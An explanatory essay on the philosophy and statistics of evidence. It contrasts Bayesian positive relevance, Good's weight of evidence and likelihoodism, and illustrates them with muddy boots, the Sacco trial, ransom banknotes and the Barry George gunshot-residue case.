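# Information and evidence: why information counts as evidence only relative to a claim

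## What information, evidence and claims are

Muddy boots in the hall of a house make it easier to believe the claim that someone has walked in the garden, but they have no bearing on the claim that the milk in the refrigerator is off. Because the same observation can support one claim and be irrelevant to another, philosophers, lawyers and statisticians commonly distinguish information, which is anything that someone has observed or recorded, from evidence, which is information that supports some claim. A claim is a statement that may be true or false and that someone is trying to assess. Other writers call it a hypothesis, a proposition or, in older legal books, a *probandum*, a thing to be proved.

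American courts use a version of this idea. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), an item is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and that fact matters to the case. The committee that advised on the rule added that relevancy is not an inherent characteristic of an item but "exists only as a relation" between the item and something to be proved. Evidence can be relative in this sense without being a matter of opinion. Similarly, Leeds can only be north relative to another place, but it is north of London whatever anyone thinks.

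### Data, information and facts

"Evidence" is hard to define. David Schum, an American scholar who came to the subject from psychology and mathematics, reports in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* (2005) that the Oxford English Dictionary led him in a circle. He settled for comparing the word with the related terms data, information, fact and knowledge.

Tecuci, Marcu, Schum and colleagues distinguish data, information and evidence in their 2016 book *Knowledge Engineering*. Data are uninterpreted signals, such as the number 6, the colour red or a row of dots and dashes. Information is data with a context that gives them meaning: 6 am, a red traffic light, the distress call SOS. Nearly all information will never be evidence in any inquiry. For example, Schum's driveway is long, steep and miserable to clear of snow, and about the only question on which they can imagine this bearing is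 why he and his wife bought the house. Items of information, they write, "become evidence only when their relevance is established". This wording favours one side of a dispute, because "established" suggests that somebody must have made the connection, not merely that one exists.

Information scientists often picture these terms as a ladder. The version described in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) goes back to Russell Ackoff, who in 1989 put data at the bottom, followed by information, knowledge and wisdom. Dammann, writing on health informatics, adds evidence between information and knowledge and uses it to test hypotheses. The boots suggest that an item can be evidence relative to one claim and not to another, whereas a ladder suggests that an item, once it becomes evidence, remains so.

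Facts need separate treatment because people often use "the facts" to mean "the evidence". Tecuci and colleagues imagine a witness, Bob, who tells the police that a Ford ran a red light. It is a fact that Bob said this, since the officers heard him, but that the Ford ran the light is an inference. Tecuci and colleagues call the event E and Bob's report of it E*, and warn that people who treat E* as if it were E ignore every doubt about Bob. The police want to know whether the Ford's driver is responsible for a Toyota hitting a light pole at the same junction. To conclude this from E, they must also suppose that the Toyota's driver saw the Ford and swerved to avoid it, and either supposition may be false.

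### Three questions about any item

Schum sorts such doubts under three headings. *Relevance* is whether the item bears directly or indirectly on any claim at issue, *credibility* is whether we can believe it, and *force* is how strongly it bears on a claim. He insists that no item comes with these already established, and that somebody has to argue for them from what the item contains and from the situation.

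With the boots, the answer to "so what?" is that gardens are muddy and people who walk in them bring the mud home. Credibility depends on how the information came in. If a child reports the boots, Schum would ask whether she believes what she is saying, whether she formed the belief by looking or by expecting, and how good a look she got. For an object that people can inspect for themselves, he asks instead whether it is authentic and whether the process that produced it was reliable and accurate. (Whether anyone can answer these questions without knowing the claim is a dispute of its own.)

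His usual example is the trial of Nicola Sacco, whom Massachusetts executed for killing a payroll guard in a 1920 robbery. The prosecution told the jury that a bullet marked III and numbered Exhibit 18 had killed the guard. Witnesses described a gunman who used one weapon throughout, but the three other bullets from the body could not have come from the gun that fired Exhibit 18. Nobody at the trial asked whether Exhibit 18 was the bullet the surgeon had removed.

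The same trial shows that evidence can be relevant but have very little force. Sacco was carrying a pistol when he was arrested, and a policeman testified that he had tried to keep Sacco from putting his hands under his coat. The judge admitted this testimony as relevant and later told the jurors that it was powerful because it showed that Sacco knew he had killed the guard. Schum needed eight steps to get from the policeman's words to Sacco's knowledge, each with its own generalisation about how people behave. One was that people who mean to escape from arresting officers are usually conscious of having committed a crime. Sacco had another explanation, which was that he had been handing out seditious literature, then a crime. Schum managed to build the argument but judged it extremely weak.

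### The object in the labelled bag

In everyday speech, evidence is a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) describes it as the sort of item one might put in a plastic bag and label "Exhibit A", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* starts from a gun, a bloody knife and a set of fingerprints. Detectives collect evidence, clerks mislay it and corrupt officers plant it, and nobody can do these things to a relation.

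This way of talking does little harm in a courtroom, because the claim is on the charge sheet and everyone present knows it. But that also makes the claim easy to overlook. The bag keeps the same label from the crime scene to the laboratory to the court, so being evidence comes to look like a property of the knife, like its length. In a tax case, the same knife would not be evidence.

Patterson (1965), in *The Types of Evidence*, went further and denied that the object is evidence at all. Suppose the question is whether D killed H, and the court has a pistol, a love letter, a hat and a key. Patterson argued that these objects are only the basis of evidence. A jury can reason only from a statement about them, such as that D owned the pistol or had a key to H's house, and even that statement is of no use until someone connects it to the proposed conclusion. This view is sensible, because a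 pistol has a weight, a maker, a serial number and an owner, and people choose which of these to state according to the question at issue.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson reaches a similar view through a different argument, summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that hypotheses explain evidence, and that we can explain why a knife is bloody but not the knife itself, so evidence must consist of things that can be true or false. The encyclopedia also gives a natural reply, that when Newton explained the tides, he seems to have explained something that happens in the sea, not the content of a sentence.

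The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes four senses in which lawyers use the word "evidence": the testimony or object that a party produces in court, the fact that it establishes, a premise from which one can infer something that matters to the case, and whatever the law admits. In its example, an expert testifies to a fingerprint match and turns out, under cross-examination, to have lied. The expert's evidence stays in the court's record, but lawyers will say that there is no evidence that the accused was in the room. If evidence means a premise for an inference, "irrelevant evidence" is a contradiction in terms. In an ordinary theft case, the fact that the accused's favourite colour is blue is not evidence in that sense, though testimony about it would be irrelevant evidence in the sense of what a party produces.

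### Prior, likelihood and posterior

There are several competing mathematical systems for measuring the force of evidence, and Schum discusses four. The most widely used is based on Bayes' rule, and the example of the boots shows how it works.

Suppose that, before anyone looks in the hall, the chance that someone has walked in the garden today is 25%. This is the *prior probability* of the claim. The chance of muddy boots in the hall is 0.6 if someone did walk in the garden and 0.1 if nobody did, since mud can get in other ways. These two numbers are *likelihoods*, meaning probabilities of the information given some assumption. The *likelihood ratio* is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so the boots are six times as probable if the claim is true as they are if it is false.

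The probability of the claim once the boots are known is its *posterior probability*. To find it, imagine 400 days like this one. On 100 of them someone walks in the garden, and 60 of those days end with muddy boots in the hall. On the other 300 nobody does, and 30 of those days end with muddy boots all the same. That makes 90 days with boots, 60 of which had a walk. As a formula:

P(walk | boots) = (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.225 ≈ 0.67

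The boots therefore raise the probability of the claim from 25% to about 67%. The calculation is quickest in odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 3, or two chances in three. Schum writes that a ratio of 5 entitles a person to raise a prior belief "by a factor of 5", but this is true only of odds, since multiplying a probability of 25% by 6 would give 150%.

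It is easy to confuse a likelihood with a posterior. The likelihood here, 0.6, is the probability of the boots given the walk, while the posterior, 0.67, is the probability of the walk given the boots. The two numbers are close only by coincidence. If the prior were 1%, the likelihoods would stay the same but the posterior would be under 6%.

Muddy boots turn up on 90 days in 400, and presumably just as often when the milk is off as when it is fresh. Both likelihoods are then 0.225 and their ratio is 1, so the boots should not change anyone's belief about the milk. The legal scholar Richard Lempert proposed in 1977 that relevance in court depends on whether this ratio differs from 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose the blood at a crime scene is type A, the accused has type A blood, and so does half the suspect population. The likelihoods are 1.0 if he is guilty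 and 0.5 if he is innocent, a ratio of 2. That would raise a prior of 25% to 40%, which makes the match relevant but far from proof. The committee's note on the American rule uses the phrase "A brick is not a wall" for this difference between relevance and proof.

The numbers in the boots example are invented, but a householder could replace them with real ones by keeping count over many days. No such count is possible for Sacco's guilt, because the payroll robbery happened only once. The philosopher Mario Bunge concluded that talk of probability in law is pseudoscience, because in his view probability measures only random events. Schum, one of those whose work Bunge criticized, replied by challenging him to name one piece of science free of subjective judgment.

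### Three readings of "evidence is relative"

People who agree that evidence is relative may still disagree about what it is relative to. In a doctoral thesis at Durham, Huang sorts theories of evidence by the device each one uses to connect material with a claim, and calls this device a "relevance-mediating vehicle". There are at least three candidates for it.

The weakest reading is that evidence needs a claim. The boots are evidence only in relation to a claim, such as that someone walked in the garden. The two likelihoods also require a claim, because they are the probability of the information if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false.

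A stronger reading adds a rival claim, which is another statement that would also explain the boots but cannot be true if the first one is. Suppose the only rival worth considering is that the wearer walked in the field behind the house and not in the garden. The probability of finding muddy boots in the hall is 0.6 after either walk, so the boots don't favor either claim. On this reading, "the boots are evidence of a walk in the garden" is incomplete until someone names the rival claim. The earlier calculation didn't show this because its 0.1 was the probability of muddy boots given only that the wearer had not walked in the garden, which covers both walks in the field and days spent indoors.

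Evidence may also need background beliefs about how the information and the claim are connected. The 0.6 rests on beliefs that the garden is muddy at this time of year and that people in this house take their boots off in the hall. A visitor who thinks the garden is paved might not count the boots as evidence. Schum calls such generalisations the "glue" of an argument, and people who hold different ones can draw opposite conclusions from the same information. In Patterson's example, D wrote a love letter to H's wife. A juror who believes that a man in love wants the woman to himself will treat the letter as some evidence that D killed H, while a juror who believes that a man in love will not do anything to hurt her will treat it as some evidence that he didn't.

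A person can accept one of these readings and reject another. For example, Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks, are a sign of measles. Someone might say that they were evidence of measles before any doctor had noticed the connection. That person accepts that evidence is relative to a claim but denies that it depends on anyone's beliefs.

Some philosophers reject all three as conditions on being evidence. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything they know, while Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that it is the person's current mental states. On either view, someone who has seen the boots already has evidence, even with no claim in mind. When that evidence is evidence *for* a claim is a separate question.

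## Evidence as whatever changes the probability of a claim

On the most common account, information is evidence for a claim when it makes the claim more probable. Philosophers call this the *positive relevance* view. Most of the people who hold it are Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes' rule. If E is the information, H is the claim and b is the background that someone already takes for granted, then:

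E is evidence for H, given b, when P(H | E and b) > P(H | b)

E is evidence for a claim H if learning E raises the probability of H, and evidence against H if it lowers that probability. If the probability stays the same, E has no bearing on H. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (Evans, 2019) calls this the "principle of evidence" and builds a theory of statistics around it.

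The definition has to include the background because it can change whether an item counts for or against a claim. The French philosopher Jean Nicod, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that an F that is also G favours the law that all Fs are G, so a white swan would favour "all swans are white". But the British statistician I. J. Good later described a background against which seeing a black crow makes it *less* probable that all crows are black.

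The definition compares two probabilities of the claim, whereas the likelihood ratio compares two probabilities of the information. They always give the same verdict. Leaving b out to keep the formula short, Bayes' rule can be rearranged as:

P(H | E) / P(H) = P(E | H) / P(E)

So the claim becomes more probable exactly when the information is more probable given the claim than it was overall. The overall probability P(E) is an average of the likelihood if H is true and the likelihood if H is false, weighted by how probable H is. With the muddy boots, the likelihoods were 0.6 and 0.1 and the average was 0.225. A number is above its average with another number only if it is the larger of the two. P(E | H) is therefore above P(E) exactly when it is above P(E | not H), which is to say when the likelihood ratio is above 1. (The claim must start with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, since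 no information can move it from either end.)

A visitor who has no idea how often people walk in the garden can still tell that the muddy boots are evidence of a walk, if she knows that muddy boots are more likely after a walk than without one.

### Self-information and weight of evidence

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by how improbable it was. The *self-information* of an event E is −log P(E), measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. As O'Flanagan (2025) explains in *The Mathematics of Questions*, learning something that had a probability of 1/2 provides one bit, and learning something that had a probability of 1/4 provides two. The logarithm allows the information from independent facts to be added. Muddy boots in the hall had a probability of 0.225, so finding them provides about 2.2 bits. This calculation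 involves no claim about a walk, a garden or anything else.

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, used a different quantity, the *weight of evidence*:

W(H : E) = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by the ratio is equivalent to adding the weight to the log odds, so someone with several independent items can add up their weights. The boots have a weight of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, in favour of a walk, and a weight of 0 for the claim that the milk is off. Their self-information is 2.2 bits in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the claim. The weight is defined only for a particular claim H, because H appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

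The two quantities are connected, because self-information limits how much support an item can give. P(E | H) cannot be more than 1, so the rearranged form of Bayes' rule implies:

log [P(H | E) / P(H)] ≤ −log P(E)

An observation with a probability of 1/4 can at most quadruple the probability of any claim, and an observation that everybody expected can hardly support anything. The boots raised the probability of a walk from 25% to 67%, which is 1.4 bits of support out of the 2.2 that this limit allows. O'Flanagan notes a second limit, the self-information of the claim. A claim with a probability of 1/2 can gain only one bit, because its probability cannot go above 1.

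The limit applies to the change in the claim's probability, not to Good's weight, which measures the change in the claim's odds. The boots' weight of 2.6 bits is larger than their self-information. If mud could only get into the house after a walk, their weight would be infinite.

There is also no limit on how strongly a small amount of information can count *against* a claim. O'Flanagan's example is a whole number between 1 and 100. Twenty-five of these numbers are prime, so the claim that the number is prime starts with a probability of 25%. Learning that the number is even provides only one bit. But only one of the 50 even numbers, 2, is prime, so the probability falls to 2%, a change of −3.6 bits.

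### The number on a banknote

Suppose a shopkeeper reads the eight-digit number on a banknote. If all 100 million possible numbers are equally likely, reading the number gives her log₂ 100,000,000, or about 26.6, bits of information. But the number is not evidence that it will rain tomorrow. The note was just as likely to have this number whether or not rain is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weight of evidence is 0.

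Now suppose the police have circulated the numbers of 500 notes that a family paid as ransom, and the shopkeeper finds her note's number on the list. The bank reuses its eight-digit numbers in different series, and the list leaves out the series, so an ordinary note can match by chance. The chance that her note would have this particular number is 1 in 500 if it came from the ransom and 1 in 100 million if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 200,000, and the weight is 17.6 bits.

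If 500 million notes are in circulation, the prior probability that any one of them came from the ransom is one in a million. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by 200,000 gives about 1 to 5, or a probability of about one in six. Counting notes gives the same answer. Each eight-digit number appears on about five ordinary notes, and a listed number also appears on one ransom note, so the shopkeeper is holding one of about six notes with that number.

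| Claim | Number on the note | Self-information | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain tomorrow | Any | 26.6 bits | 1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| The note is from the ransom | On the list | 26.3 bits | 200,000 | 17.6 bits | From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 6 |
| The note is from the ransom | Not on the list | 26.6 bits | 0 | Minus infinity | From 1 in 1,000,000 to 0 |

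A listed number provides slightly less information than an unlisted one because six notes have it instead of five. Most of that information is relevant to the claim that the note came from the ransom. If the shopkeeper had learned only that her number was on the list, she would have received 17.3 bits, and the probability of the claim would still have risen to one in six. The other 9 bits identify which of the 500 listed numbers it is. They don't affect the probability of that claim, but if the police had recorded which notes went into which bag, they would be evidence about which bag the note came from.

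### Polarity and strength

*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez, 2025) treats information and evidence as the same thing conceptually and physically, but says in a footnote that evidence for A has a "polarity" that information about A lacks. In Good's weight, this polarity appears as a plus or minus sign. The boots have a weight of 2.6 bits for the claim that someone walked in the garden and −2.6 bits for the claim that nobody did. Self-information can never be negative.

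Their own measure of evidence is less convincing on this point. They propose that P(A | B) measures the evidence in B for A. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, it is still 30% given the banknote's number, so on this measure the number contains 0.3 of evidence for rain. But 0.3 is the probability of rain once everything has been taken into account, and the banknote's number contributed nothing to it.

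Evans takes the opposite position, that probabilities do not measure evidence. In his example, someone in a population of N has committed a crime and left DNA with a trait that m people share. A suspect has the trait. The probability that he is guilty is 1/m, which may be very small, but it was 1/N before the match, so the match multiplied it by N/m. In a city of a million people where 1,000 share the trait, the match raises the probability of guilt a thousandfold, but only to 0.1%. A prosecutor who calls the suspect almost certainly guilty has confused the likelihood, which is 1, with the posterior. A juror who ignores the match because guilt is still improbable mistakes the probability of the claim for the strength of the evidence.

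Evans measures strength by the ratio P(H | E) / P(H). He accepts that others could use the difference between the two probabilities, or the factor by which the odds change. All three measures classify the same items as evidence for or against a claim, but they can rank the strength of two items differently. Christensen (1999) relays an argument for ratios. Raising one claim's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred seems far more important than raising another's from 0.26 to 0.272, although the second difference is slightly larger. The first ratio is 10 million and the second is about 1.05.

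### Relevance in American courts

The American test of relevance, Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, closely resembles the Bayesian definition. It compares the probability of a fact with what that probability "would be without the evidence", as the definition compares P(H | E and b) with P(H | b). A change in either direction counts, so evidence can be relevant whether it helps or hurts the accused. The rule also requires the fact to matter to the case, which determines the claims that evidence must bear on. Proof that a driver's speedometer was broken makes it more probable that he did not know his speed, but a court has no reason to hear that proof if the offence does not depend on what he knew.

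The advisory committee's note in the U.S. Code treats relevance as a relation, not as a property of the item, and draws on a 1941 law review article by James. The committee added that whether the relation exists depends on "principles evolved by experience or science", which the rule does not supply. James Bradley Thayer, an American scholar of evidence law, had argued in 1898 that the law "furnishes no test of relevancy" and leaves the matter to logic and general experience.

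The rule also requires very little of each item. In the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary on its own Rule 401, a litigant argued that courts should exclude any item that could not establish a disputed fact by itself. The answer was that this would remove the parts of a case before anyone could test the whole. The federal committee thought any stricter standard "unworkable and unrealistic". John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence was a standard work, had wanted one. He held that each item needed a "plus value" beyond the minimum, partly because juries might exaggerate slight evidence. His critics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, replied that a judge can exclude an item because it would waste time or prejudice the jury, but that these reasons concern courts and juries, not how the item bears on the claim.

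A more serious objection is that "probable" in the rule may not mean mathematical probability. The legal scholar Ronald Allen imagines an accused man who drove to a certain town on a certain day. The prosecution says he went there to commit a murder, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. Both stories include the drive, so its likelihood ratio seems to be 1, but a court would still admit evidence of the drive. Michael Pardo and Allen conclude that an item is relevant if one side's explanation accounts for it, even if the other side's explanation does too.

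This example is a weaker objection to the Bayesian definition than it seems. An innocent man might have visited his mother, but on most days he presumably would have stayed at home. The drive is therefore more probable if he is guilty than if he is innocent, taking all the ways of being innocent together. The likelihood ratio is 1 only when someone compares the prosecution's story with the defence's story alone. Pardo and Allen have a better example in the maps and floor plans that courts admit to help a jury follow other evidence, since many of these would not change the probability of anything in dispute on their own. Defenders of the likelihood ratio can reply that it was never meant to be the only test.

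### Achinstein's swimmer

The philosopher Peter Achinstein has argued since the 1970s that something can raise a claim's probability without being evidence for it. In *Is an increase in probability always an increase in evidential support?*, Logins recounts one of Achinstein's examples, in which a champion swimmer enters a pool. This makes it more probable that he will drown, since people rarely drown on dry land. But it seems absurd to call this evidence that he will drown.

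A Bayesian might first point out that the increase is small. Suppose the champion swims nine days in ten and has a one-in-a-million chance of drowning on any given day. The news that he swam today had a probability of 0.9, so it can multiply the probability of any claim by at most 1/0.9. His chance of drowning therefore rises to at most about 1.1 in a million. It would be natural for people to ignore such weak evidence and say there is none.

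Achinstein doesn't accept this explanation, and another of his examples shows why. All 1,000 tickets in a lottery have been sold, 100 to John and one to Bill. Someone then destroys every ticket except theirs, and the winner is drawn from the remaining 101. Bill's chance of winning rises almost tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 101. Achinstein still holds that the destruction of the tickets is evidence that John won, but not that Bill did. He makes the same point about riding in an elevator, which raises a person's risk of injury in an elevator accident from zero to 1 in 6 million. His reason is that the resulting probability is so small, and he considers the size of the increase irrelevant.

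These examples rest on Achinstein's view that evidence for a claim must be a good reason to believe it, and that nothing can be a good reason to believe each of two incompatible claims. Bill and John cannot both have won, but on the positive relevance view the destroyed tickets are evidence that Bill won and also evidence that John won.

How strongly the destruction supports each claim depends on the measure. By Evans's ratio, it supports the two claims equally, because it multiplies both probabilities by 9.9. By Good's measure, the weight is 3.3 bits for Bill, whose odds go from 1:999 to 1:100, and 9.8 bits for John, whose odds go from 1:9 to 100:1. A Bayesian who uses weights can therefore say that the destruction is much stronger evidence for John than for Bill, but she still has to say that it is some evidence for Bill.

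### Increasing support and having enough of it

The usual Bayesian reply is that "evidence" covers two things. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, calls them incremental support, which an item gives a claim by raising its probability, and overall support, which is the claim's probability given everything known. Logins illustrates the difference with a negative result from a home pregnancy test. The result makes pregnancy less likely, but such tests miss many pregnancies, so it may take a blood test to settle whether someone is pregnant. On this reply, the swimmer's trip to the pool gives a little incremental support to the claim that he will drown, but the claim's overall support remains negligible. If so, Achinstein's examples count against defining overall support as an increase in probability, which no Bayesian proposed.

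Achinstein answers that the word has only one meaning. He points out that salaries can be high and can increase, but nobody thinks "salary" has a separate sense meaning an increase in salary. Logins agrees, and also agrees that the swimmer's trip is not, in the ordinary sense, evidence that he will drown. But he draws a different conclusion because he rejects Achinstein's assumption that a claim cannot become *more* supported unless it ends up supported. Logins compares "supported" with adjectives such as "pure". One sample can be purer than another even though neither is pure. Likewise, the claim that Bill won can be more supported after the tickets are destroyed, although it is not supported.

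In *Subjective and Objective Confirmation*, Patrick Maher gives another defence of positive relevance, based on what listeners infer from a speaker's choice to say something. If a friend says there is evidence that the champion will drown, people will assume she has evidence more alarming than his swimming schedule, so her statement could be true and still mislead them. Achinstein published a reply, and Logins thinks this kind of defence dismisses ordinary judgments too quickly.

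Some readers think the dispute is only about words, and they have a point, but the choice of definition would affect what people do. In the LessWrong discussion *Evidence and counterexample to positive relevance*, one commenter coined "fortitudinence" for raising a claim's probability and "veritescence" for making it more likely than not, and asked what else there is to find out once someone knows which of these an item has. Another participant observed that if evidence is whatever raises a claim's probability, anyone looking for evidence that Barack Obama will be in a plane accident would have to report that he is flying today.

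Achinstein's alternative has a more serious problem. If nothing can be a good reason to believe two incompatible claims, the threshold for evidence seems to be a probability of at least a half, because two incompatible claims could both reach a lower one. A listed number would then not be evidence that a banknote came from a ransom, since the probability only reaches one in six, but hardly any detective would agree with that. The same threshold would exclude a blood match that raises the probability of guilt from 25% to 40%, although several such items together might prove the case. The probability-raising definition is more useful to someone still gathering evidence, while Achinstein's is closer to what people want when they ask whether there is evidence that something happened and expect an answer they can act on.

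### Whether evidence has to raise the probability

A simple compromise would be to require evidence both to raise the probability of a claim and to make it high. High probability alone is not enough, because a man's taking birth control pills would then be evidence that he will not get pregnant. Roush (2004), in *Positive Relevance Defended*, points out that the combined definition would deal with cases in which the probability rises but stays low. Achinstein rejects this definition because he thinks evidence sometimes doesn't raise the probability. His own account relies on explanation as well as probability.

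In one of Achinstein's examples, the *New York Times* reports that Bill Clinton owns 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and then the *Washington Post* reports the same. Achinstein puts the probability that Clinton will win at 999/1,000 after each report, so the second report doesn't change the probability, even though it seems to be strong evidence. Roush replies that Achinstein is treating the *Times* as infallible, though it prints corrections. If the first report could be wrong, and the *Post* did not simply copy it, the second report makes it more probable that Clinton owns the tickets and therefore that he will win.

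In the other, harder example, David takes a medicine that relieves his symptoms within two hours in 95% of cases. Fifteen minutes later he takes a second medicine, which works in 90% of cases but completely blocks the first. His chance of relief has fallen from 95% to 90%. Achinstein says that taking the second medicine is still strong evidence that David will get better, since it is 90% effective and is now the only medicine that can help him.

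Roush considers a worried friend of David's. If she knows nothing about either medicine, learning that David took both will reassure her, and it counts as evidence under the definition because 90% is higher than his chance of recovery without treatment. If she already knows about the first medicine and someone promises her new evidence that David will recover, she will be annoyed to hear about the second, which makes her slightly less confident. Achinstein replies to Roush, in a passage Logins quotes, that evidence only has to supply a good reason for believing something, not a better reason than the person already had. But the friend already had a good reason to expect David to recover, and learning about the second medicine made it slightly weaker.

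## Evidence as what separates rival claims

David's friend judged the second medicine by whether it made his recovery more probable than before. Likelihoodists, a school of philosophers and statisticians, ask instead which of two claims makes the information more probable. They hold that information can only be evidence for one claim over another, and that nobody needs to say how probable either claim was to begin with.

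Their central principle is the *law of likelihood*, which the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking put forward in 1965. If H1 and H2 are claims and E is the information, then:

E favours H1 over H2 when P(E | H1) > P(E | H2)

The statistician A. W. F. Edwards and the biostatistician Richard Royall developed the idea that evidence separates rival claims. Royall used the likelihood ratio, P(E | H1) / P(E | H2), to measure how strongly evidence E favours hypothesis H1 over its rival H2.

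The ratios in the previous section mostly compared a claim with its denial. A likelihoodist can compare a claim with any rival, which often makes the numbers easier to find. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in a row. The probability of this is 0.73 if the coin lands heads 90% of the time and 0.125 if it is fair, so the three heads favour the first claim over the second by a factor of about 5.8. But "the coin is not fair" has no definite likelihood, because a coin can be unfair in many ways and we would need to know how probable each one is to take an average. Statisticians call a claim *simple* if it fixes the probability of every possible result. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, a critic of the law, points out in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) that Royall generally applies it only to simple claims, which narrows its use.

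*QUOL* reports that the American philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Darwin used the law to argue for common ancestry, and that Arthur Eddington used it to argue that the bending of starlight during an eclipse favoured Einstein's theory. Likelihoodists consider the law more objective than Bayesian measures because it leaves out prior beliefs. *QUOL* questions this, since people sometimes disagree about likelihoods and sometimes agree about priors that rest on historical data.

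### What to believe and what the evidence favours

In 1997 Royall separated three questions about a test result: what to believe, what the result is evidence for, and what to do. Shetty, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play*, use "confirmation" for the first and "evidence" for the second. Confirmation is the change in a single claim's probability, which depends on what someone believed beforehand, while evidence is the likelihood ratio between two claims, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

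Shetty and colleagues use the example of a chest X-ray for tuberculosis. A positive result has a probability of 0.7333 in people with the disease and 0.0285 in people without it, a ratio of 25.7. Statisticians often treat a ratio of 8 as strong evidence. But a 1987 survey found only 9.3 cases of tuberculosis per 100,000 people, and with that prior, someone with a positive X-ray has only about a 0.24% probability of having the disease. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the evidence for tuberculosis is strong but the confirmation is weak, and that the result seems paradoxical only to people who confuse the two.

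The contrast depends partly on how they measure confirmation, since they subtract the prior probability from the posterior. The X-ray raises the probability by only about 0.002, but that is an almost 26-fold increase by Evans's ratio. Likelihoodists and Bayesians can disagree about which of two claims an item of information supports only when both claims could be false.

Hacking himself came to doubt that the ratio is a good measure of the strength of evidence. He objected in 1972 that the same ratio may not represent the same amount of evidence in different applications, as Vieland recounts in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2016). Vieland agrees, but thinks statisticians could calibrate the ratio to correct for this.

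### Forensic science and pairs of propositions

Many forensic scientists work in a likelihoodist way. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which brings together more than 60 laboratories, has a guideline on reporting what findings mean, and ENFSI (2016) introduces it to lawyers. Scientists who follow this approach assess a finding under at least two claims, called propositions, usually one for the prosecution and one for the defence. They tell the court how much more probable the finding is under one than under the other, and leave the jury to decide how probable it is that the accused is guilty.

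Comparing how probable the evidence is under each rival claim protects against a common mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a child abuse case in which a prosecutor points out that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of non-abused children do. If only 3% of abused children rock too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse, even though the prosecutor's figure sounds incriminating.

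Scientists also have to decide what kind of claim to compare. The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence* arranges the possible claims in levels. Source-level claims concern where a trace came from, activity-level claims concern what somebody did, and offence-level claims concern whether it was a crime. (A further level, below source, concerns whose DNA a profile is, leaving aside what material it was in.)

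In the Society's invented example, two masked men rob a couple at home, and one of them ties the woman's wrists with a pair of tights. DNA on the tights matches a suspect. If the question is whose DNA it is, the likelihood ratio might be a billion. The suspect then says he was in the same pub as the woman that evening, and that his hand brushed the legs of a woman in tights as he passed her on the stairs. The robbed woman confirms that a man touched her legs there but cannot say who.

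If the suspect may have touched the tights in the pub, his DNA could be on them whether or not he tied the woman up. The match alone then does little to separate the claim that he was the intruder from the claim that somebody else was. The scientist would have to find out how much DNA there is and where, since gripping the tights to tie a knot would probably leave more of it, and in different places, than brushing past them. The ratio falls because the scientist is comparing different claims, and the Royal Statistical Society stresses that "nothing about the evidence has changed".

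### A particle in Barry George's pocket

On 26 April 1999 somebody shot the British television presenter Jill Dando in the head outside her home in London. Nearly a year later, police searched Barry George's flat and found a coat. According to the Court of Appeal's *George v R* (2007), the forensic scientist Robin Keeley found one particle of gunshot residue in an inside pocket. It was about a hundredth of a millimetre across and had the same constituents as the residue in the cartridge case and in Dando's hair.

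At the trial, Keeley went through each innocent way the particle could have got into the pocket and called each one "most unlikely". Nobody asked him how likely it was that a gunman's pocket would still contain a single particle a year later. The jury convicted George of murder in July 2001.

Ian Evett of the Forensic Science Service had felt uneasy about newspaper reports of the trial. That November he asked Keeley to estimate the probability of each possible finding under two claims:

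| Finding | If George shot Dando | If he did not |
|---|---|---|
| No particles | 99 in 100 | 99 in 100 |
| One or a few particles | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Many particles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Evett called these ballpark figures and said only their relative sizes mattered. The ratio is 1 in every row, so on Keeley's estimates no result of the search could have helped to show who killed Dando. The Royal Statistical Society suggests that an expert who had made such estimates beforehand would have expected to find nothing and would have known that this was uninformative. The particle might still have been evidence about something else. If George had said he had never fired a gun, it could have counted against him, but he was an admitted gun enthusiast.

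The Court of Appeal decided that the experts' evidence had misled the jury and quashed the conviction in November 2007. The judge at the retrial excluded the particle as evidence, and the jury acquitted George.

Norman Fenton and colleagues then argued that the particle may not have been neutral. Their summary, *Barry George case* (2013), explains that a ratio of 1 shows that evidence is neutral only if one of the two claims is the denial of the other. Keeley's pair in the table meets this condition, but the Forensic Science Service's later report compared "George shot Dando" with "George had nothing to do with the incident", which leaves out other kinds of involvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on the most charitable reading, Keeley was comparing the claim that George shot Dando with the claim that somebody had compromised the coat. Those claims could both be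 true or both be false.

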